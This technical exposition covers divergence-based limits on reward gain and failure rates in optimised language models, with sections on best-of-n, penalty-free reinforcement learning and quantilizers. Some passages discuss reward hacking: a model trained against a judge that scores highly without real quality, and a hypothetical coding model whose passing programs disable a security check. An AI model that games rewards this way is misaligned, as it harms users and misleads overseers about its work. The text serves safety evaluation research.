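Now let f be t(r − m). The left side becomes t times the gain and, by the sub-Gaussian condition, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, where it equals

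$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

So KL is at least gain²/(2σ²), and a gain of 3σ implies at least 4.5 nats. An exponential tilt of a normally distributed reward has exactly this minimum KL. At a gain of 3σ, the same tilt has a chi-squared divergence of about 8,100, roughly 900 times the minimum of 9 for that gain.

Mroueh stresses that no training algorithm can beat this ceiling, since it depends only on the tails of the reward under the base model. With heavier tails, the same gain needs less divergence. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, the ceiling rises by c × KL, where c is a scale parameter. If c = σ, a gain of 3σ implies a minimum divergence of only about 1.4 nats. A developer who wrongly assumes normal tails will therefore overstate the minimum deviation.

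Mroueh's paper also bounds the gain using the spread of rewards under the tuned model, σ_Q. The gain is at most σ_Q times the square root of twice the swapped divergence, KL(P‖Q). If training raises rewards by 3σ and narrows their spread to σ/3, the swapped divergence is at least 40 nats, which means the tuned model has almost stopped producing much of what the base model produced.

The sub-Gaussian bound gives a lower limit on the divergence. The KL penalty gives an upper limit, but only if the tuned model does at least as well as the base model on the penalised objective. With σ = 1, λ = 0.1 and a reward gain of 3, the lower limit is 4.5 nats and the upper limit is 30 nats.

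### The square-root pattern in experiments

Experiments had shown the square root before anyone explained it in these terms. In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the score from their gold reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and the coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. The α term makes the score grow in proportion to √KL, and the β term makes it decline later. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, which is consistent with the sub-Gaussian ceiling.

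In most of their reinforcement learning runs, they used no KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty's effect was much like that of stopping the run early, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a judge model with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) at every weight. A penalty can still limit divergence in such a run, but the divergence it allows may be more than enough for reward hacking.

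Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them from N comparisons between pairs of responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

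$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1+2pN)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum is the ceiling already derived. The second arises because N comparisons involve at most 2N responses, of which about 2pN are relevant. Without information about any others, a policy can do no better than pick the highest of those 2pN, and the highest of k normal variables is at most about σ√(2 log k) above the mean.

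To test the pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. If comparisons for one prompt carried no information about the other prompts, p would be 1/1,000 and the data term would be 6.4 nats. Once KL passes the data term, more divergence cannot raise the ceiling on the true reward. True reward can therefore level off whether the policy has stopped moving or is still moving fast.

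### Why a small gain does not show that a model stayed close

All the bounds on gain imply that a large gain requires a large deviation. The converse is false, because a policy can keep its average reward exactly the same while replacing nearly all its outputs with others that score equally well.

For a reward that only records whether an answer is right, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts. Let q be the base model's success rate and z the tuned model's. Then

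$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \left[z\log\frac{z}{q} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-q}\right] + z\,\mathrm{KL}(Q^+\,\|\,P^+) + (1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q^-\,\|\,P^-)$$

where Q⁺ and P⁺ are the two models' distributions over right answers, and Q⁻ and P⁻ over wrong ones. The success rates determine the bracket and nothing else.

Suppose a coding model's success rate rises from 20% to 95%. The bracket comes to 1.34 nats. Suppose also that every working program the tuned model writes disables a security check, while only 1 in 1,000 of the base model's working programs did. This adds 0.95 × log 1,000, or 6.6 nats, without changing how often the tests pass. A developer looking only at the rewards would correctly infer a divergence of at least 1.34 nats. The actual divergence is about 7.9 nats, mostly because of the shift to insecure programs.

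A developer can use the reward gain as an alarm, because it sets a minimum on the divergence. Suppose the deviation budget is a chi-squared divergence of 5. If rewards have risen by 3 base standard deviations, the divergence is at least 9 and the model has exceeded its budget. If they have risen by only half a standard deviation, the divergence is at least 0.25, but it could still be far above 5. Certifying that the model is within budget requires an upper limit, which has to come from the KL penalty, the sampling method or a direct measurement.

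### The exact limit on reward gain

For the exact tilt, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an equation. It follows from the earlier expression r(y) = λ log(Q*(y)/P(y)) + λ log Z. The average of the right side under Q* is λ KL(Q*‖P) + λ log Z, and its average under P is −λ KL(P‖Q*) + λ log Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{gain} = \lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q^*)\right]$$

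The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. In the three-answer example it is 0.80 + 0.59 nats, and the tilted model's gain is half of that, 0.70. The equation holds however heavy the tails of the reward are, as long as the averages exist.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in presenting this as disproving the square-root pattern. For a normally distributed reward, both KL terms equal σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ, which is exactly σ√(2KL). For other sub-Gaussian rewards, σ√(2KL) is an upper limit on the gain.

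The equation is hard to use directly because it involves a model that nobody has trained. But the gain equals the covariance, under the base model, between r and exp(r/λ)/Z, so it can be estimated from base model samples alone. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them and weights each in proportion to exp(r/λ). The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain, and the weighted average of r/λ minus the logarithm of the estimated Z estimates the KL divergence. Repeating this for many λ traces the *frontier*, the highest reward that any policy can reach at each level of KL.

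In their tests, about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most of the curve, while 10 or 100 underestimated the achievable reward and ended the curve too early. The curve ends early because the KL estimate is algebraically the same as the weight-based formula D̂ for soft best-of-n, which never exceeds log n. With 10,000 samples, the estimate cannot exceed about 9.2 nats however small λ becomes, and the estimated frontier on their safety task ends at 9.14. An estimate close to log n therefore reflects the sample size more than the tilt.

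### Best-of-n reaches the limit and reinforcement learning falls short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this frontier with three real methods on two tasks. The safety task used Zephyr-7B and prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. The other task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B. The methods were best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, and two forms of reinforcement learning, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected, in steps of limited size. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

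Best-of-n lay on or near the frontier at every KL level in both tasks, and the two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO, lay well below it. The figures for GRPO and PPO are the best from a sweep of training settings. The highest gains on the safety task within the range of the frontier are given below.

| | Largest reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% |
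| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% |

The direction of the gap matches what Gao and colleagues found earlier in a quite different set-up. Its size is less certain, because the newer experiments used small models and such methods are sensitive to their settings.

The gap has an exact meaning for anyone who wants to infer deviation from reward. Take a tuned model Q and choose λ so that the tilted distribution has the same average reward as Q. Splitting log(Q/P) into log(Q/Q*) + log(Q*/P) and averaging under Q gives

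$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The first term is the minimum divergence needed to reach the model's reward, and a developer can read it off the frontier. It is a tighter lower limit than the sub-Gaussian bound and needs no assumption about tails. The second term is the extra divergence that brought no reward. In a plot of reward against KL, it is the horizontal distance from the model's point to the frontier.

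For best-of-n the second term is small, so the reward is a good guide to the divergence. The term is substantial for PPO and GRPO, and its size can't be inferred from the reward. These methods also lack a ready-made limit on divergence like the one n provides. The extra divergence may be harmless, such as a new habit of writing in bullet points, or it may be the missing security check from the coding example. One plausible cause is that training adjusts a single set of weights for all prompts, so an update that helps with one prompt also changes the answers to others.

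### When best-of-n approaches the tilt

The ratio Q/P is nFⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n, where F is the reward quantile, and exp(r/λ)/Z for the tilt. The two ratios are equal for every output only if log F equals (r − b)/((n − 1)λ) for some constant b. Rewards then have a maximum b and fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount with mean (n − 1)λ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this is the only case of exact equality when rewards never tie. They also study a version with d equally likely outputs. The two methods are not exactly equal there, but the KL divergence between them shrinks as 1/d².

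For long outputs, the two methods become similar under weaker conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for outputs made of independent tokens with a reward that adds up over the tokens, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to outputs in which each step depends on the one before. Both results require n to grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the extended result, the divergence per token vanishes, but the total over a long output need not become small. In the 2024 paper's numerical check on randomly generated distributions with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000.

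Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards that contains the product exp(R/λ) · exp(−KL/2), where R is the width of the reward range. Because the tilt's KL is at most R/λ, the second factor can never fully offset the first, and the bound grows as λ shrinks. For λ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is far too large to be useful.

The two methods can have similar rewards and KL divergences but raise the probability of rare outputs by very different factors. Suppose the reward is normally distributed under the base model. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats and gains 1.77 standard deviations, while the tilt with the same KL gains 1.92. An output whose reward is in the top one-millionth becomes at most 16 times as likely under best-of-16. Under the tilt, an output at the threshold of that group becomes about 1,400 times as likely, and the factor grows without limit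 as the reward increases. The results on how close the two methods are therefore do not show that the cap of n also applies to a trained model.

### Training without a penalty

The limit gain/λ exists only when λ is positive, and many current recipes set λ to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, calls leaving out the KL term common practice. Its developers removed the term to allow less restricted updates and found that this did not cause over-optimisation or instability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO that also drops the penalty. The company DeepSeek varies the strength of the penalty by subject. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty or none can give better results in areas such as mathematics.

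Some training runs still use the KL penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, keeps it for stability. In a test on a smaller model without the penalty, the probabilities computed by the training software and by the software that generates answers drifted apart, and the reward collapsed. A penalty kept for stability still limits divergence.

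With a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filter described earlier as λ shrinks towards zero, so its divergence and its cap stay finite. When λ is exactly zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the objective makes no reference to the base model. Every distribution over passing outputs is then equally good, including one that always returns the same strange program. The objective doesn't favour the filter over the others, so the limit on KL and the cap no longer apply.

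Most of these methods still use *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. That change is measured from the model just before the update, not from the base model, so changes can compound. If a rare token's probability rose by 20% at each update, it would be about 80 million times as high after 100 updates. Clipping may still help in practice. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's restraint on individual steps made the divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly, and seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did. They observed this in particular runs, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on divergence in other runs.

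A positive penalty weight in a technical report is not enough either, because the λ in the formulas must be in the same units as the reward. GRPO divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which effectively multiplies λ by that standard deviation. On a pass/fail prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, a nominal weight of 0.1 acts like about 0.01. The penalty must also be a faithful estimate of KL. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper corrects a widely used estimator whose gradients were biased, and with a biased gradient, training is not guaranteed to move toward the tilted distribution.

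Finally, the penalty may refer to a different model from the one that was tested. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models and then merging them by *on-policy distillation*, in which a single student model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities. This stage minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from the student to the specialists, and the base model does not appear in that sum. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls the sequence of supervised training, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation the standard paradigm. KL divergences do not add up along such a sequence. Even if a student is close to a specialist and the specialist is close to the base model, the student's divergence from the base model can be much larger than the sum of the two. Likelihood-ratio caps do combine, so a student within a factor of 10 of a specialist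 that is within a factor of 10 of the base model is within a factor of 100 of the base model. But distillation reduces an average divergence and does not cap the likelihood ratio.

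## From a deviation budget to a limit on bad behaviour

A divergence combines every change between two models into a single number, but a safety guarantee only concerns a rise in failures. The same short derivation works for every f-divergence and gives the best possible limit on failures based only on the divergence and the base failure rate. This limit is often too weak to be useful when failures are rare.

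### Reducing each output to failure or no failure

Fix a definition of failure, and let q be the probability of failure under Q. Now ignore everything about an output except whether it is a failure. The base model becomes a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability ε, and the tuned model becomes one that does so with probability q. By the data-processing inequality, discarding information never increases an f-divergence, so the coins are no further apart than the models:

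$$\varepsilon f\!\left(\frac{q}{\varepsilon}\right) + (1-\varepsilon)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}\right) \le D_f(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Let D be a known upper limit on the right-hand side. Once q is above ε, the left-hand side never falls as q increases, so the largest q that keeps the left-hand side at or below D is the limit on the tuned model's failure rate.

Testing gives only an upper limit on the base failure rate ε, but we can safely use that limit in place of ε because a larger ε always gives a larger limit on q. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) combines the data-processing inequality with a similar monotonicity argument to prove limits on learning algorithms. The reduction to two coins is older. In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) find versions of it throughout the earlier literature.

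The bound also applies to averages over prompts. Both models receive the same prompts, so the divergence between their prompt-and-answer pairs is the average of the divergences on individual prompts. The guarantee then limits only the average failure rate, so the whole increase may fall on a few prompts.

This is the tightest bound that ε and D alone can give. Multiplying P's probability of every failure by q/ε, and of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), gives a model Q that fails with probability q. The ratio Q/P takes only two values, so the divergence of Q from P equals the left-hand side exactly. When q is set to the limit, Q has divergence D and fails as often as the bound allows, so an evaluator who knows only ε and D cannot rule it out.

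Solving for q gives a formula for each measure.

| What the evaluator knows | Limit on the failure rate q |
|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ D | ε + D |
| KL ≤ D | largest q with q log(q/ε) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−ε)) ≤ D |
| Chi-squared ≤ D | ε + √(ε(1−ε)D) |
| Q/P ≤ M for every output | Mε |

The KL version has no closed form, but a computer can solve it by repeatedly halving an interval. Gerchinovitz and colleagues list explicit approximations. One of them, q ≤ (D + log 2)/log(1/ε), is slightly too high when D is large and much too high when D is small. Another, q ≤ ε + √(D/log(1/ε)), is better when D is small.

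### One method, several guarantees

The table applies these formulas to best-of-16, using the divergence values that Mroueh derives. The last row uses the exact worst case over all rewards, 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁶, which is the probability that at least one of 16 draws is a failure.

| What the evaluator knows | Value for best-of-16 | Limit if ε = 10⁻⁴ | Limit if ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.78 | 78% | 78% |
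| KL | 1.84 nats | 26% | 17% |
| Chi-squared | 7.26 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | 2.33 nats | 0.57% | 0.018% |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 16 | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| The method itself | 16 independent draws | 0.16% | 0.0016% |

Every row describes the same system, and every limit is correct, but at ε = 10⁻⁴ the KL limit is over 160 times the exact worst case. Lowering the base failure rate a hundredfold lowers the cap's limit a hundredfold and the chi-squared limit tenfold. It lowers the KL limit only slightly and the total variation limit hardly at all.

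The limits differ because some measures increase much more than others when a rare output becomes common. Suppose a model raises a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 10%, a thousandfold increase, and keeps the base model's relative proportions for all other outputs. Its total variation from the base model is 0.10 and its KL divergence is 0.60 nats. Both are below the values for best-of-16, so limiting either measure to its best-of-16 value does not rule out a 10% failure rate. The same limit on chi-squared divergence or the largest probability ratio does rule it out, because the model's values are about 100 and 1,000, far above best-of-16's 7.26 and 16.

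Raising the probability of a rare failure from ε to q uses roughly ε f(q/ε) of the divergence budget, so the limit on q depends on how fast f grows. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) express the worst-case probability of extreme events in terms of f in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. For total variation, f grows in proportion to the ratio q/ε, so a fixed divergence can move a fixed amount of probability onto an event however rare it was. For KL, f grows slightly faster than the ratio, which gives the rate of 1/log(1/ε) already stated for rare outputs. For chi-squared, f grows with the square of the ratio, which gives the rate of √ε.

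Rényi divergences fill the gap between KL and the cap. For an order α above 1, the divergence D_α is the logarithm of the average of (Q/P)^(α−1) under Q, divided by α − 1. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, use an inequality that, for a single event, becomes

$$q \le \left(\varepsilon\, e^{D_\alpha}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

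At order 10 the limit for best-of-16 is 0.24%. As the order increases, D_α approaches log M and the formula becomes Mε. They argue that KL is weak because it is only the mean of log(Q/P), while bounding rare events requires control of all the moments of log(Q/P). They also object to caps, because a cap forces the tails of Q to shrink at least as fast as those of P, which they consider untenable in many applications.

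The order of the four limits changes when failures are common. If the base model fails 10% of the time, the cap of 16 gives no information. The KL limit is 92%, the chi-squared limit is 91%, and the total variation limit is the lowest at 88%. The exact worst case is 81%.

### Losses of different sizes

The formulas also cover a loss between 0 and 1, with ε and q as the average loss under P and Q. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove this by pairing each output with a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and counting the pair as a failure if the number is below the loss. The probability of failure then equals the average loss. The random number is drawn the same way under both models, so it adds nothing to the divergence. A loss with a larger maximum can first be divided by that maximum.

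This version uses only the average, which can hide a lot. An average loss of 10⁻⁴ might come from one disaster in 10,000 replies or from a trivial flaw in every reply, and in the second case no reweighting of the base model's outputs can do much harm. A bound that uses the whole distribution of the loss L starts from the function f*(s), defined as the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. By this definition, st is never more than f(t) + f*(s). Setting t = Q/P and s = (L − κ)/λ, multiplying by λ and averaging under P gives, for any number κ and any positive λ,

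$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \kappa + \lambda D + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{L-\kappa}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

λ is a free parameter and need not be a training penalty. Under mild conditions, minimising the right-hand side over λ gives exactly the highest average loss that any Q within the divergence limit can have. The averages on the right are all taken under the base model, so an evaluator can estimate them by grading base model outputs.

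For KL, choosing the best κ leaves λD + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)], and the worst-case model is the tilted distribution with the loss in place of the reward. For a ratio cap of M, the worst average loss is the base model's average loss over the worst 1/M of its outputs, or the worst 6.25% when M = 16. For chi-squared, a simple upper limit is the base model's average loss plus the square root of the product of its loss variance and the divergence, by the same argument as for reward gain.

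These calculations belong to *distributionally robust optimisation*, the study of decisions that work well across a set of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the duality theory for sets of distributions defined by a limit on an f-divergence. A typical application protects a fixed decision rule against a change in the population. For example, Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, learns rules for assigning people to a welfare-to-work programme in one group of counties and tests them in others. With an optimised language model, the population of prompts stays fixed and the decision rule changes, but the mathematics is the same.

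The 2019 review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a proof that training a classifier against the worst case in an f-divergence set yields the classifier that is best on the original distribution. Similarly, with D fixed, the limit on q depends only on ε and rises with it, so ranking base models by worst-case failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by tested failure rate. The bound therefore cannot show which of two base models with the same tested failure rate would fail less often after optimisation.

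### Deviation budgets

Setting q equal to the tolerated rate δ and solving for D turns the bound into a budget. The table lists these budgets for δ = 10⁻³ and compares them with the divergence of best-of-10.

| Measure | Budget if ε = 10⁻⁴ | Budget if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0081 | 1.0 | 4.26 |
| KL (nats) | 0.0014 | 0.0059 | 1.40 |
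| Total variation | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.70 |

With ε = 10⁻⁴, best-of-10 is safe by this standard, since its failure rate cannot exceed 0.1% whatever the reward. But its KL divergence is about a thousand times the KL budget, and its chi-squared divergence is more than 500 times the chi-squared budget. Even best-of-2, which at most doubles the failure rate, has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, far above the KL budget.

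The budgets are so small because they allow for a model whose whole divergence comes from producing more failures. Failures make up at most one output in a thousand, so raising their rate tenfold while leaving everything else almost unchanged adds very little divergence. Best-of-10 changes the probability of nearly every output, and most of its divergence has nothing to do with failures, but the total divergence alone does not show this.

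An evaluator who knows the mechanism can distinguish them. For each number β of at least 1, the *hockey-stick divergence* E_β is the largest value of Q(A) − βP(A) over all events A. Since failure is one of those events, q ≤ βε + E_β. At β = 1 this is the total variation bound, which gives 78% for best-of-16. At β = 15.976, E_β is only about 0.0000012 and the limit falls to 0.16%, the exact worst case. For best-of-n, an evaluator can compute E_β for every β from n, and these values are enough to recover the exact worst case, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, at every base failure rate.

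Alternatively, an evaluator can fix the divergence and the tolerated failure rate, then find the highest base failure rate for which the bound still guarantees that tolerance. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) call this the *perturbed risk level* in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*. For best-of-16 and δ = 10⁻³, it is about 1 in 16,000 using the cap, 1 in 7.3 million using chi-squared and 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰ using KL. No base failure rate is low enough using total variation, because its limit is always at least 78%.

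At 95% confidence, the cap therefore requires about 48,000 test conversations with no failures, and the chi-squared bound requires about 22 million. Testing the best-of-16 system directly would take 3,000 conversations with no failures, which uses the same 48,000 draws but gives people far fewer replies to grade. The advantage of the cap is that one test of the base model remains valid for any scoring model the developer adopts later.

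Heinlein and colleagues found the same pattern in a control problem. They took 25 normal distributions with different means and spreads and, for each measure, chose the reference distribution that needed the smallest limit to cover all 25. To keep violations below 1% under all 25, the violation rate under the reference distribution had to be below 0.49% with a ratio cap of 2.05, and below 0.03% with a chi-squared limit of 0.36. They list the required rate as zero for KL, Hellinger and total variation, although the equation for KL gives about 2 in 100 billion. The ratio cap allowed the highest reference rate for every target violation rate below 40%, but it required a reference distribution with wide tails.

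### A precedent in image classification

*Randomised smoothing*, a well-known method of certifying image classifiers, uses the same reduction. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies moves from P to a nearby Q. The certificate must show that the winning label still wins under Q.

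*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses f-divergences to extend this approach to arbitrary kinds of noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restates the result, with each noisy copy counted as a vote for the winning label, the runner-up or anything else. The guarantee holds if the winner has at least as many votes as the runner-up in every distribution over these three outcomes that is within the divergence limits. Otherwise, the vote shares and divergences alone cannot support a guarantee.

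Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the attacker moves the image by σ/2, and 99% of noisy copies receive the correct label. The KL divergence is 0.125 nats, and the failure-rate formula limits wrong labels to 9.2%, so the correct label still gets the most votes. The exact Gaussian ratio gives a limit of 3.4%. The KL bound is loose here too, but a loose bound can be enough when the correct label only needs the most votes. A safety case that allows only one failure in 1,000 leaves much less room for a loose bound.

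The designer of a smoothed classifier chooses the noise, and so knows the divergence for any attack of a given size. The divergence is also known for best-of-n, but not for ordinary fine-tuning. Rose and Oprea extend the method to attacks on training data, where combining noise with random subsampling makes the exact ratio too complicated to compute directly. They recommend using hockey-stick divergences wherever possible and otherwise computing Rényi divergences of all orders. Evaluators of language models could do the same if they can measure these divergences.

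### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

All these limits assume that optimisation favours failures as strongly as the known constraints allow, which may not be true in practice. For example, if the reward is unrelated to the failure, best-of-16 leaves the failure rate at ε. A developer who trains a model to write clearer summaries could reasonably object that a KL of 1.84 nats is no reason to expect weapon instructions in 26% of replies.

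Statisticians have made similar complaints about KL. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) study problems such as using 200 years of data to estimate the wind speed that a city will exceed once in 1,000 years. They show that any KL neighbourhood of a commonly used distribution, however small, typically contains distributions with infinite mean or variance. Worst-case losses can then be infinite, and they call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting". They keep the worst-case approach but replace KL with divergences of order above 1, whose worst-case tails are heavier than the reference but not absurdly so, and leave the choice of order to the modeller.

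That remedy works because the pessimism has two sources. In the best-of-16 example, assuming that the reward favours failures raises the limit from 0.01% to 0.16%. Using only the method's KL divergence, and ignoring everything else about the method, then raises it to 26%. A better measure than KL divergence, or knowledge of the mechanism, removes this second source without any assumption about the reward.

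The first source is harder to remove, since a proxy reward can be reliable on ordinary outputs and badly wrong on rare ones, as in the three-answer example. A developer could actually reach the 26%, with the same 1.84 nats, through ideal KL-penalised training with λ = 0.12 on a reward that gives 1 to failures and 0 to everything else. No developer would choose that reward deliberately, but a flawed proxy might come close to it on some class of outputs, and the developer could not detect this from a KL measurement alone.

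To show that the reward disfavours failures, the company needs examples of failures to score, but tests usually find none. After 30,000 clean conversations, for example, it has no failures from the base model. It could score harmful replies written by testers, but those might differ from the ones the model produces by itself.

Suppose instead that a longer test finds ten independent failures, and the reward model ranks none of them in the top 17% of replies to its prompt. Best-of-16 makes only replies in that range more likely. With 95% confidence, no more than about 26% of the base model's failures fall in that range. Failures in the range become at most 16 times as likely and the rest become no more likely, so the overall failure rate rises at most 4.9-fold instead of 16-fold. Finding ten such failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100,000 conversations. The 4.9-fold limit applies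 only to that reward model and that kind of failure.

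## Quantilizers: setting the amount of optimisation from a harm budget

With best-of-n, the developer chooses a number of samples and then works out how much harm that number allows. With a *quantilizer*, the developer instead starts by deciding how much harm to tolerate and derives from that how strongly the system may select. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

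### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution P over actions and a utility function, such as a proxy reward, to rank them. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together hold a share q of P's probability, then picks one at random with probability proportional to P. From here on, q stands for this share rather than a failure rate. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer returns a random action from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates P, and as q approaches zero it approaches always taking the best action that P can produce. This is the filter described earlier, with the cut-off set so that a share q of base outputs pass.

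Each action above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely, and each action below it gets probability zero. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_y P(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of P, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if there is no limit on how bad a single action can be, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly.

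As with any such filter, the likelihood-ratio cap is 1/q and the KL divergence is log(1/q). The chi-squared divergence is q(1/q − 1)² + (1 − q), or 1/q − 1. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16 but a higher KL divergence (2.77 nats against 1.84) and a higher chi-squared divergence (15 against 7.26). In return, it gains more reward. If rewards are normally distributed under P, the gain is 1.97 standard deviations, against 1.77 for best-of-16.

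A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n outputs from the base model and picking at random among the k that score best. The cap on how many times more likely any output can become is then exactly n/k, because an output with base probability P(y) appears nP(y) times on average among the draws, and the system picks each copy with probability at most 1/k. With 160 draws and k = 10, the cap is 16. This version is easy to build for single replies from a language model, although LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

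### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Suppose the designer knows only that the cost is never negative and averages at most k under P. For a given policy Q, let M be the largest value of Q/P, and let y* be the output where it occurs. The designer can't rule out a cost function that equals k/P(y*) at y* and zero everywhere else, because it averages k under P. Its average under Q is kM. No other permitted cost function has a higher average under Q, because Q makes no output more than M times as likely as P does. The worst-case average cost of Q is therefore kM.

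Keeping the worst-case harm at or below a tolerated level C requires M ≤ C/k. The policy gets the most utility within that cap by giving the best output M times its base probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. These outputs make up 1/M of P's probability, so with M = C/k the result is a quantilizer with q = k/C.

It also follows that the choice has to be random, because a policy that always returns one output y has a cap of 1/P(y), which is extremely large for a long text. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that when actions form a continuum, any method that settles on a single action has unlimited worst-case loss. This includes methods that choose the action by weighing reward against similarity to human demonstrations.

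### Choosing q from a tolerated cost

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, defines harm as the amount by which the proxy overestimates the true value. If this overestimate averages at most c under P and the designer accepts an average of r, the quantilizer should keep a fraction c/r.

Suppose a model writes database maintenance scripts, and the proxy is an estimate of the money each script saves. The estimate ignores accidental damage. Under the base model, the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20, and the damage averages at most $2 per script. A company that tolerates average damage of $40 per script can set q = 2/40 = 0.05.

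| q | Estimated saving above the base average | Worst-case average damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2 | −$2 |
| 0.5 | $16 | $4 | $12 |
| 0.2 | $28 | $10 | $18 |
| 0.05 | $41 | $40 | $1 |
| 0.01 | $53 | $200 | −$147 |

The tolerance sets the smallest permissible q, but a larger q may be better. In this example, the guaranteed net benefit peaks near q = 0.18, while at q = 0.05 possible damage cancels almost all of the benefit.

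Establishing the $2 average is the hard part. If one script in a million does $2 million of damage and the rest do none, the average is $2, but a test of 10,000 scripts has only a 1% chance of including a harmful one. A failure rate is easier to bound. If testing shows that the base model fails at most once in 10,000 outputs and the company tolerates one failure in 1,000, it can set q = 0.1.

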